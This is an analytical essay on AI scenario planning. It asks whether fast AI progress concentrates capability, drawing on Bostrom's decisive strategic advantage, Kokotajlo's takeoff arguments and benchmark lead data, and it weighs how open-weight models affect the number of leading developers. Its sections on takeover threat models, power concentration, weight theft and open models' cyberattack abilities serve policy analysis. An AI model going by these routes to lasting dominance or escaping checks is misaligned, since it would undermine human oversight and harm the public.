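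The IPCC report, by contrast, assigned no probabilities to its scenarios and called none of them the most likely. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that a low probability reflects only what the assessors know, which is often very little for extreme outcomes. Assessors who dismiss a severe outcome because they gave it a low probability are more likely to be surprised by it.

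People who judge whether a scenario is credible can be badly wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* opens with Brigadier General Billy Mitchell's proposal that aircraft could sink battleships. The US Secretary of War called the idea "so damned nonsensical and impossible" that he offered to stand on the bridge during the attempt. In 1921 Mitchell's bombers sank a captured German battleship in a test. But people remember this story because Mitchell was right, and nobody collects stories about the many proposals that officials were right to dismiss.

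### The case for keeping them

Defenders of unlikely cells reply that a scenario can be plausible without being probable. Abdelwahed and colleagues use a definition under which a scenario is plausible if it can happen, and planners should treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. Ranking scenarios by likelihood would remove many of the futures that nobody has prepared for.

Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program on this principle, which generates chains of events under fixed rules without favouring likely ones. They gave it the relationships among six countries as of 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events per scenario. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. The program produced eight scenarios, and across all eight, five of the pairs went to war. Three wars did break out among these countries in the next five years, and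 each appears at the end of a scenario. This is encouraging, but the researchers published in 2026 and could already have known which wars had happened when they chose the countries and the rules. In a second test, on shipping disruptions, the scenarios for the Suez Canal missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

People may not separate plausibility from probability when asked to, which is a problem for this side. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this on 264 graduates they recruited online. Participants studied diagrams of what drives Covid deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, saw a current figure for each, and gave a high and a low estimate. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" values and another "surprising" values.

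With the simpler house-price diagram, the average gap between the high and low estimates was about £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". With the more complex diagram, the gaps were about £85,000, £83,000 and £213,000. Taking both diagrams together, "plausible" gave a slightly wider range than "probable" for house prices, but the two words did not differ reliably for Covid deaths. "Surprising" gave a wider range than either word on both subjects. Based on their answers to a final questionnaire, participants seemed to understand "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way.

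The participants were not professional planners, and they estimated single quantities rather than judging combinations. But a facilitator who asks a workshop whether a cell is plausible will probably find out whether people think it is likely. The distinction between plausible and likely may be sound in theory and still fail to protect unlikely cells in practice. The researchers recommend asking for surprising outcomes, so their finding doesn't support dropping those cells either.

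Another reason to keep unlikely cells is that the experts who link two axes may all be making the same mistake. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) warns that expert panels are prone to bias about the probability of extreme events, and that the usual search for consensus may leave less room for diverse pathways. If a panel agrees that a cell is empty only because its members rely on the same sources, dropping the cell would remove the scenario most likely to expose the mistake.

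But experts can also share the opposite error, overlooking a link that exists and keeping a cell that can never happen. The possibility of a shared error is a good reason to avoid a probability of exactly zero, but it doesn't establish how far above zero the probability should be.

Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that planners should combine the two concepts in more varied ways rather than choose between them. One sensible combination is to use plausibility to decide whether a cell stays in the matrix and probability to decide how much effort it gets. At a phi of 0.8, a favoured cell is nine times as likely as an unfavoured one, so the unfavoured cell deserves equal effort only if preparing for it would do nine times as much good when it occurs.

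### Both arguments applied to "fast and dispersed"

If the team in the unequal-odds example is right that every fast future is concentrated, "fast and dispersed" is implausible and both sides would drop it. The choice to drop it therefore depends on whether the team is right to be certain that fast progress concentrates capability.

Suppose the team is only 80% sure of the link and thinks that otherwise the axes are independent. "Fast and dispersed" would have a probability of 12% if the axes were independent, so its probability is now 0.2 × 12%, or 2.4%. "Fast and concentrated" has a probability of 27.6%, almost twelve times as much. People who would drop the unlikely cell can fairly say that it should not get a quarter of anyone's planning budget. But writing a scenario costs far less than preparing for it, and a government might pay for the writing even if the scenario has only a 2.4%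 chance.

CFG's experience gives some support to keeping the cell. Late in its project, after Chinese developers had released competitive open-weight models, CFG added an ending with many dispersed developers to its rapid-takeoff scenario. Events over a few months were enough to prompt the addition, and a team with expert reviewers found a path to such a future credible enough to publish. CFG assigned no likelihoods, so the addition is not evidence that this future is probable.

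For a government, the cell is also far from redundant, because many developers racing each other pose a different problem from one dominant developer. A government that can describe a credible path to "fast and dispersed" should probably keep it, but as a shorter scenario than the others. The labour ministry can leave it out without deciding how probable it is, because it would need the same retraining programmes in either fast cell.

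## Fast progress and concentrated capability

Whether "fast and dispersed" deserves a full scenario depends on how reliably fast progress concentrates capability. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Followers trail the leading developer by a roughly fixed length of time.
2. The faster AI progresses, the more capability the leader gains in that time.
3. Once AI systems do AI research, the leader's better systems widen the gap further.
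4. A large enough gap gives the leader lasting power.

Together, the first two premises give a formula:

gap = rate × lag

The rate is how quickly capability grows, and the lag is how long followers take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the lag is four months and capability means the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If task length doubles every four months, the leader's systems can complete tasks twice as long as its followers' systems can. If task length doubles every month, the lag covers four doublings, and the leader's systems can complete tasks 16 times as long.

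The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for taking such gaps seriously in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the end point a "decisive strategic advantage", which one participant in an online reading group on the book defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination (Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 7*, 2014).

Takeoff speed matters here because rivals can only compete with the leader while takeoff lasts. If the nearest rival is four months behind, the leader finishes a two-week takeoff before the rival starts, but the same rival takes part in nearly all of a ten-year takeoff.

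### Whether the lag stays fixed

Many people concluded from this that a slow takeoff would keep several powers in balance. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. He accepted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage.

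He concluded from military history that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past 300 years. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910 about nine times in ten. If progress is 10 times faster, a 3-year lead gives the same advantage as a 30-year lead did, and if it is 100 times faster, about four months is enough. He thought technology projects often had leads of that length.

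This is the gap formula with the Industrial Revolution as the unit of progress, and the result depends heavily on keeping the lead. In Kokotajlo's own sketch, a one-year lead narrows to six months midway through takeoff. A six-month lead amounts to at least 30 years of industrial progress only if AI progress is at least 60 times as fast, which is well into the upper half of Christiano's range.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two developers that keep all their discoveries secret with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

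If most discoveries are public, faster research shrinks the leader's lead in time. Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that nobody else knows, and the whole field produces 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If public research then speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and everyone can use the results, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. Kokotajlo came to see this as a strong automatic force against any one project pulling away in a takeoff that many projects share.

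The first premise therefore holds only if followers have to rediscover what the leader knows. Even then, the lag may shrink, because faster research may speed up some of the work behind it for everyone. Other work, such as building data centres, hiring people and getting permits, takes about as long however fast the research goes. The table shows what happens to a four-month lag when progress becomes four times faster, so that task length doubles every month.

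| What happens to the lag | New lag | Leader's advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|
| None of it shrinks | 4 months | 16 times |
| Three months shrink fourfold and one month stays fixed | 1.75 months | 3.4 times |
| All of it shrinks fourfold | 1 month | 2 times |

In the last row, progress is four times faster and the leader is no further ahead than before. How strongly speed and concentration are linked depends on the part of the lag that does not shrink.

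"Slow" also has a different meaning in this debate than in many scenario matrices. Kokotajlo's slow takeoff packs decades or centuries of industrial change into a few years. If a matrix defines slow progress as gains over several decades, his whole discussion belongs in the fast row, and it does not show that progress that slow would concentrate capability.

### AI that does AI research

The third premise adds feedback. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which an AI system does much of the work of improving itself. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the speed of takeoff, he expected a loop of self-improvement to begin after that point. The summary disputes his overall argument for a fast takeoff.

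The feedback can produce very large gaps. Suppose the leader's first doubling of task length after crossover takes a month, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. When a follower four months behind reaches crossover, the leader has completed just over seven doublings and can handle tasks about 150 times as long as the follower can. Without feedback, the leader's tasks would be 16 times as long.

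But feedback does not lengthen the lag by itself. If the follower has similar staff and equipment, it goes through the same doublings four months later. The doublings must eventually slow down, because otherwise infinitely many would happen within five months. When the leader reaches whatever limit stops it, the follower catches up. A short takeoff may therefore produce a huge gap in capability that lasts only a few months.

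Crossover has a larger effect on where progress comes from. Grace notes that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. After crossover, most of the leader's new ideas come from its own systems, and it can keep them secret. The public research that shortened the lag in Kokotajlo's revised model then matters much less.

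This is the best reason to expect a threshold. A leader below it depends on the same papers, people and tools as its rivals, so speeding up the whole field does little to separate them, whereas a leader above it can progress without sharing. Kokotajlo still thought that doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive advantage. That is an informal judgement, but few developers could reach such a share without automated research.

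### How followers catch up

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom lists the movement of staff and interns among the ways AI research spreads. He adds that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publication builds their reputations. A company that keeps everything secret may therefore find it harder to hire the people it needs, at least until AI can replace them.

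Copying still takes time. Bostrom notes that the originator of an idea may have a short monopoly even if it tells everyone, because others have to understand the idea and put it to use. If that takes a month, a follower falls a quarter of a doubling behind when task length doubles every four months, but a whole doubling behind when it doubles every month. Companies also do original research partly so they can absorb other people's. The quickest copiers are therefore likely to be the few laboratories already near the frontier, so copying may keep four laboratories in the lead without helping a fifth catch up.

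Theft is harder to assess. Kokotajlo argued that spying and leaks would not speed up 10 to 100 times just because AI progress did, since they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But the Soviet Union had to build an industry before it could use what its spies learned, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters needs only chips to run it. One theft could therefore remove most of a lead at once, although the thief would still need comparable researchers and equipment to keep up afterwards.

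A follower can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. This doesn't require theft, but it takes access to the stronger model and time for a training run. If distillation takes three months and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every month, then by the time a perfect copy is finished, the leader's newest model can complete tasks eight times as long. The leader can also prevent distillation of its best model by using it only inside the company.

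Shared suppliers can spread capability or concentrate it. Most frontier developers depend on the same few firms for advanced chips, so a better chip helps all of them. But when chips are scarce, the developer with the most money or the best contract gets them first, and a government that controls a supplier can cut off foreign rivals.

Followers might also combine. Kokotajlo thought a coalition for sharing AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would amount to one more large project. Such a coalition could stop a single company from dominating while leaving fewer independent developers, which a scenario builder would have to count as a step towards concentration.

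### The turnover of leading models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, as of June 2026, the lead had changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model led for about seven weeks.

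Progress sped up over the same period. By Epoch's estimate, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. A one-year lead at the earlier rate was about 8 points, and a seven-week lead at the newer rate is about 2. By this rough measure, the typical lead shrank to a quarter of its former size, whereas a fixed time lag would have made it grow as progress sped up.

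However, these figures count models, and companies often replace their own, so counting companies would show much more stability. According to Epoch's scores, the top position changed six times between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and mid-June 2026. In four of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro interrupted OpenAI's lead, for 23 days in November and December 2025.

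Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch's later scores put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Each model's uncertainty range spans more than 10 points, so these scores can't reliably show which one was better.

The gap between released models is a poor guide to the lag between companies. When GPT-5.5 Pro was released in April 2026, it scored about 5 points above the best model from any other company. At 15 points a year, rivals would have needed four months to catch up, but Claude Fable 5 almost matched it in less than seven weeks. Anthropic presumably already had a stronger model in development, so the gap between the companies was smaller than the public scores suggested.

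Leads between countries last longer than leads between companies. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models, scored 153.2 on its release in May 2026, six months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4. Measuring concentration by country rather than by company would therefore place the same period closer to the concentrated end of the axis.

This record is fairly good evidence against a strong link between speed and concentration at the pace of 2024 to 2026. But it covers only one period, when heavy investment in AI both sped up progress and funded more competitors. It also predates AI systems directing most AI research, so it is weak evidence about what happens above the threshold.

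### Computing power and the cost of staying in front

The concentration of computing power limits how many developers can work at the frontier, because few companies or states can buy the enormous number of advanced chips required. So far, though, more computing power has given developers a head start rather than a permanent lead. Epoch estimates that V4 Pro, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2026, took about a seventh as much computation to train as GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 149.7, while GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, scored 150.0. Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, so the ratio could be far off.

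Automated research would make unequal computing power matter more. A company with three times as many chips as its rival can run more experiments today, but it still has to find good researchers. If AI did the research, that company could also run three times as many researchers of equal quality. In Kokotajlo's comparison, the leader would then have the faster car, and the follower would fall further behind in time as well as in distance.

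A limited supply of chips can also hold the leader back. If compute-heavy experiments and long training runs slow progress, as Davidson acknowledges they could, a leader with no more chips than its rivals would struggle to pull away, however capable its systems were. The effect of automated research on concentration therefore depends heavily on who owns the chips when that research begins.

Slow progress can concentrate capability too. Suppose each improvement at the frontier requires a much larger training run than the last, until a single run costs $100 billion. Progress would slow because so few organisations could pay, and only those few would have frontier systems. This outcome belongs in the "slow and concentrated" cell and does not require a self-improving system.

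On the other hand, competitors can catch up more easily when frontier progress is slow. Epoch AI argues that frontier models lead by so little that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without continuing to improve its models or offering better services around them. If progress stopped, cheaper methods would probably let many more developers reach the same level within a few years.

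Slow progress could plausibly lead to either concentrated or dispersed capability, depending on whether the frontier keeps getting more expensive. As in the earlier example with unequal odds, the more often slow progress leads to concentration, the weaker the correlation between the axes.

### Who develops the models and who can use them

A builder also has to decide whether concentration refers to developing the strongest systems or to using them. One company might develop the only frontier model and sell access to everyone, which would concentrate development but leave access wide. Or five companies might each develop a frontier model and share it only with chosen partners. Development would then be dispersed, but most people and governments couldn't use any of the best systems.

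Claude Mythos Preview is an example of restricted access. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in the Project Glasswing programme were already using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch says that AI appears to be finding vulnerabilities at scale. The timing fits, but the count does not show who or what found each vulnerability.

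The restriction had an obvious purpose, since the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. Such restrictions may be another way that fast progress concentrates capability, because developers have more reason to give a small group access first if dangerous abilities arrive faster than society can prepare for them. This could happen even if several developers were equally advanced.

Restricted access may then slow rivals, who cannot distil a model they cannot use and whose engineers learn less about what is possible. It also makes public rankings less informative, because outsiders cannot score a model they cannot test. Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in takeoff and keep their innovations to themselves. Sharing a model with selected partners is far less secretive than that, but if developers became more secretive, the top of the public rankings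 could keep changing while one company privately built up a long lead.

### From a temporary lead to lasting power

The fourth premise is the most demanding. Participants in the reading group on Bostrom's book discussed whether a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied in Grace's thread that even this increase would leave the team with only a modest fraction of the world's output. A developer with a budget of $50 billion would need a 200-fold increase to reach the same output, which is less far-fetched but still enormous.

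Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also thought that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, aided by advanced technology, rather than by fighting it.

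The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the sceptics. One participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world if it had used its first bombs against Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of vast territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. The American monopoly lasted four years, and the United States did not come to dominate the world in that time. A lead gives its holder lasting power only if the holder uses it before others catch up, and caution or moral objections may prevent that.

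*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in a series, observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes that a sufficiently advanced AI would let one actor disempower all its opponents. The series aims to examine concrete ways of doing this, one at a time. Until there is a convincing case for at least one, a scenario builder should treat the fourth premise as possible but not established.

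Fast progress may make concentrated power last longer even if it does not widen the leader's advantage. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that the world would have to deal with extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for. Courts, elections and treaty negotiations take months or years. Forethought argues that power-sharing agreements are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins. A six-month lead that a legislature could have dealt with given ten years might therefore become permanent in a two-year takeoff.

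Governments could also concentrate capability because no company has a secure lead. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an American company builds AI in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, begin their own intelligence explosions within months. Because the lag is so short, the US government fears that China will overtake it and consolidates all American AI development in a single project. The scenario is only an illustration, and a government might prefer to keep several suppliers, as many do for weapons. But it shows that evidence of close competition does not rule out later concentration.

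Most matrices need only the first three premises. Those are enough if the concentrated end of the axis means only that a few developers have far better systems than everyone else in the final year. A builder who takes it to mean that those developers can no longer be challenged also needs the fourth, and the link between fast progress and that end state is then weaker because one more premise could fail.

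### How strongly the axes are linked

Fast progress and concentrated capability probably go together, but only under some conditions. So far, before the automation of AI research, faster progress has coincided with shorter leads. Once research is automated, concentration becomes considerably more likely if the leader keeps its discoveries secret and has more chips than its rivals, or if a government merges the competitors. Theft or an even distribution of chips could still keep several developers at similar levels of capability.

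Suppose the builder of a matrix gives fast progress a 50% chance and expects AI to do most AI research in 60% of fast futures. The builder gives concentration an 80% chance in those futures and a 50% chance in all others, fast or slow. Concentration then has a 68% chance if progress is fast (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) and a 50% chance if it is slow. The correlation between the two axes (phi) is only 0.18, and "fast and dispersed" still has a 16% chance.

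If every fast future involved automated research, phi would rise to 0.31 and "fast and dispersed" would fall to 10%, which is still far from an empty cell. To consider that cell implausible, a scenario builder would have to believe both that fast progress requires automated research and that automated research almost always leaves one or a few developers far ahead. The evidence for the second belief is thin because it comes from models and analogies about a period nobody has yet observed.

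## Open models and the number of leading developers

In Kokotajlo's revised model, public research keeps followers close to the leader. This suggests another link between axes, since more developers should be able to stay near the frontier if they share their models and methods. A matrix that crosses open or closed AI with many or few leading developers would then have two likely cells, "open with many" and "closed with few", and two unlikely ones.

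The strength of the link depends on what "open" means. It can refer to whether developers publish their models' weights, to who can use strong models, or to who can build them.

### Publishing, using and building models

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) calls a model open-source if anyone can freely study, modify, use and build on its design and weights. A model can have many users without being open in this sense. Most leading developers sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Even when a large model's weights are published, not everyone can run it, because the hardware it needs is expensive.

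Building a frontier model takes far more resources than downloading one. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a new model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023, and cite a projection that it would rise to $1 billion to $10 billion. A university that downloads a model avoids the cost of training it, but would probably have to spend at least as much to train a better one.

A company can release both open and closed models in the same week. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5, without its weights, two days later. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150 on its Capabilities Index, a gap of around seven months of progress at the recent pace of about 15 points a year.

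A single axis for all three meanings has the same fault as UNDP's "Rapid, equitable adoption" label. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, but an axis from "everything open" to "everything closed" covers only two. It leaves out the most familiar arrangement, in which a few companies build closed models and sell access to almost anyone.

### The argument from openness to multipolarity

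The case for linking openness with many leading developers has three premises:

1. Published weights and methods let followers catch up cheaply.
2. Cheap catching up keeps the leader from pulling away.
3. Enough followers have the resources to catch up, and they stay independent of the leader.

Bostrom argued for the first two in his 2017 paper on openness, which is mostly about publishing algorithms and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. He therefore expected more actors to have AI close to the frontier, and a smaller chance that one of them would monopolise its benefits.

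Bostrom also gave a simple model of why sharing helps small developers most. Researchers find key ideas at random, at a fixed rate, and an advanced system needs several of them. Suppose it needs three, and that within ten years a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea while a group of ten has a 63% chance. If everyone works in secret, the group and the lone researcher must each find all three. The group then has a 25% chance of success and the lone researcher less than 0.1%, so the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are public, the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic.

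The same reasoning can lead to concentration. If a lot of computing power is unused and takeoff needs only one more idea, a small group that finds that idea could take control of the future. In that case, open models increase the number of contenders before takeoff but may leave a single winner afterwards.

Different forms of openness can have opposite effects on concentration. Bostrom argues that publishing science and code makes it harder for a government to take over AI development, because the knowledge is spread across many companies and countries. He argues that openness about what the systems can do makes a takeover easier, because it shows the government when and where to step in.

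Publishing a model's weights differs from publishing the ideas behind it. A follower who downloads the weights, like a thief who steals them, gets the benefit of all the computation and data used to train the model, but still needs researchers and equipment to build the next one.

Seger and colleagues object mainly to the third premise. They think openness spreads influence over how people apply AI, and they credit open-source communities with developing cheaper ways to adapt existing models. But they expect advances at the frontier to come almost entirely from leading laboratories, which can combine outsiders' ideas with their own talent and much larger training runs. They allow that open models could widen the pool of skilled people over time, which would eventually help new developers.

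If a law made every developer publish its work immediately, companies would find it harder to earn back what they spent on training. Bostrom notes that some rewards would remain, since a company can, for example, give away software to sell related services. He could not say whether such a law would speed up or slow down progress. But when a training run costs billions of dollars, the law might well leave fewer companies willing to pay for one.

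### How far open models trail

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is the most useful overall measure of how quickly open models catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

This estimate of the lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose to six months. The stricter figure fits the scores better, because open models trailed by 8 points on average, which is just over six months of progress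 at 15 points a year.

Even six months may be too low. Epoch points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the narrower question of how well open models carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI tested them on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

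On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the simulated 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it, while V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it that was not at the frontier. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on cyberattacks seemed to be narrowing.

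AISI warned that this might not last, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April 2026. Later results give the warning some support. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that the best open model is six to seven months behind on cyber.

| Published | What the estimate covers | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general capability since January 2023 | 3 months |
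| May 2026 | Epoch AI, general capability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The table doesn't establish a trend, because the tests differ and Epoch had listed no newer estimate for general capability by late November 2026. Averages over long periods also obscure large variation in the gap. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark called WeirdML, Meta's open Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully match it.

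A lag of a few months can still be a large gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51, but by then the best closed model scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests, but The Decoder reports that it was still far behind the leading American models.

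### What the lag says about the number of developers

These estimates suggest that followers can catch up, but they don't show that published weights are the reason. The leaders in these comparisons kept the weights of models such as GPT-5 closed, and the followers still came within months of them. Published methods, distillation, staff moving between developers, and the followers' own research could all have contributed, as could open models from other followers.

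The estimates also don't measure how many developers there are. Each one compares the best open model with the best closed one, so a single company that published all its models could produce a four-month lag.

In the first half of 2026, the strongest open models in Epoch's data came from a small group of Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. These companies used far less computing power than the leaders. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took less computation to train than V4-Pro, and only about a quarter of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier. It scored 148, two points below GPT-5, which had been released less than six months before. The computation estimates cover the finished models, not all the experiments behind them.

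So catching up costs much less than leading, as the first premise requires, but it is still expensive. Few companies can train models on this scale, and they are not the small groups and independent developers that people often have in mind when they say openness will spread power. Seger and colleagues' expectation has been fairly accurate in that respect, although Chinese companies have stayed closer to the frontier than a focus on the leading laboratories might suggest.

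### Many closed developers, or one open supplier

The real world came close to "closed with many" in 2026. In mid-April, the best released models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 158 on Epoch's index, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch lists all four as available through an API rather than as open weights. The companies are all American, but their models were too closely matched for any one of them to count as the dominant developer.

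"Open with few" is harder to imagine, but it could happen if one company regularly published models almost as good as any others. Its smaller rivals would stop training their own, because customers wouldn't pay for something only slightly better than a free model. The company would then be the only one still building at the frontier, even though everyone had its weights.

Openness could strengthen such a company further. Seger and colleagues point out that a developer can easily bring outsiders' improvements back into its own products, and can recruit from a community that already knows its tools. Google's Android is a partial precedent. Its source code is open, but as Bostrom notes, phones usually come with proprietary software on top, and Google has kept a great deal of control over the system.

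A supplier can't take back open weights it has published, and AISI stresses that people can copy them and run them privately for as long as they like. But the supplier could stop publishing new models, and the old copies would then fall behind, sooner if progress were fast. A country that uses Chinese open models to avoid depending on American companies may still depend on a few Chinese companies for the next version.

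Widespread use of one model can also make power look more dispersed than it is. Bostrom warns that if developers build on the same code, their systems may share a flaw in the methods used to control them. Ten organisations that run adapted copies of one model are less independent than ten that trained their own, because a hidden fault in the shared model could affect every organisation using it.

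### Competition as a cause of openness

Open models are usually said to increase competition, but competition may also lead companies to open their models. A company with the best model can charge for access, so it loses money by publishing the weights, while a company in fifth place has fewer customers to lose. Publishing may win the trailing company users, recruits, reputation and free improvements, and force the leader to lower its prices. A government whose companies trail may also favour openness because published models give its industry an alternative to foreign suppliers.

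If this account is right, the best model should usually be closed, as it has been in all of AISI's cyber evaluations since 2023. Companies should also become less open as they catch up. Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, when it trailed GPT-4 by about 13 points on Epoch's index. Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 was within three points of the best released model, and Meta offered it only through an API.

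One company's choices are weak evidence, and Meta may have had other reasons, such as fear of misuse. Alibaba is also a counterexample, since it kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 even though the model trailed GPT-5 by five points. It did publish other models in the same family. Trailing seems to make publication more attractive, but it doesn't guarantee it.

If the account is right, the link between openness and competition may be temporary. Uneven competition encourages followers to publish, but followers who catch up have a reason to stop. A scenario that begins in 2026 with several open developers could reach 2035 with the same companies and no open models at the frontier. Bostrom makes a similar point about promises to share. If a developer can switch from open to closed when it matters most, its present openness is weak evidence of who will benefit in the end.

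The direction of causation also matters to policymakers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that several developers stay near the frontier, and that the chance of someone publishing strong weights is 70% if they do and 30% if they don't. Phi is then 0.4, and anyone who sees strong open models should raise the chance of several leading developers from 50% to 70%. But if the link exists only because competition leads to openness, a law that requires publication would leave that chance at 50%.

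### The meaning of openness that is tied to multipolarity

Of the three meanings, the ability to build is by far the most closely tied to multipolarity. If many organisations have the chips, data and people to train frontier models, several will probably do so. If only one organisation has these resources, no other can match it. The table gives illustrative numbers for each meaning, assuming even odds on both axes.

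| What "open" means | Chance of several leading developers if open | If closed | Phi | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people can use strong models | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Developers publish strong weights | 70% | 30% | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Many organisations can build frontier models | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The last row is high partly because the definitions of the two axes overlap, since being able to build frontier models is the surest way to hold frontier capability. A scenario builder who crosses the two is using nearly the same axis twice, and should keep only one.

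The number of leading developers is only weakly linked to how widely models can be used, because a single developer can offer wide access and several developers can all restrict it. The link with open publication is stronger, since publishing models probably helps followers somewhat and competition probably encourages developers to publish. It is still not strong enough to remove any of the matrix's four cells, because closed models from several rivals, as in 2026, and dominance by one open supplier are both credible.

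A matrix can therefore pair the number of developers with either publication or use, and the choice should depend on the decision the matrix is meant to inform. A competition authority might care most about whether customers can switch to a free model. A cybersecurity agency has to plan for what attackers can run without supervision, whether there is one leading developer or ten. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

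## Alignment difficulty and the governance response

Speed, concentration and openness describe what developers build and who controls it. A scenario builder could instead cross a technical uncertainty, such as whether alignment is easy or hard, with a political one, such as whether the governance response is strong or weak. The governance response is what governments and developers do to restrain or steer AI once they see a reason to.

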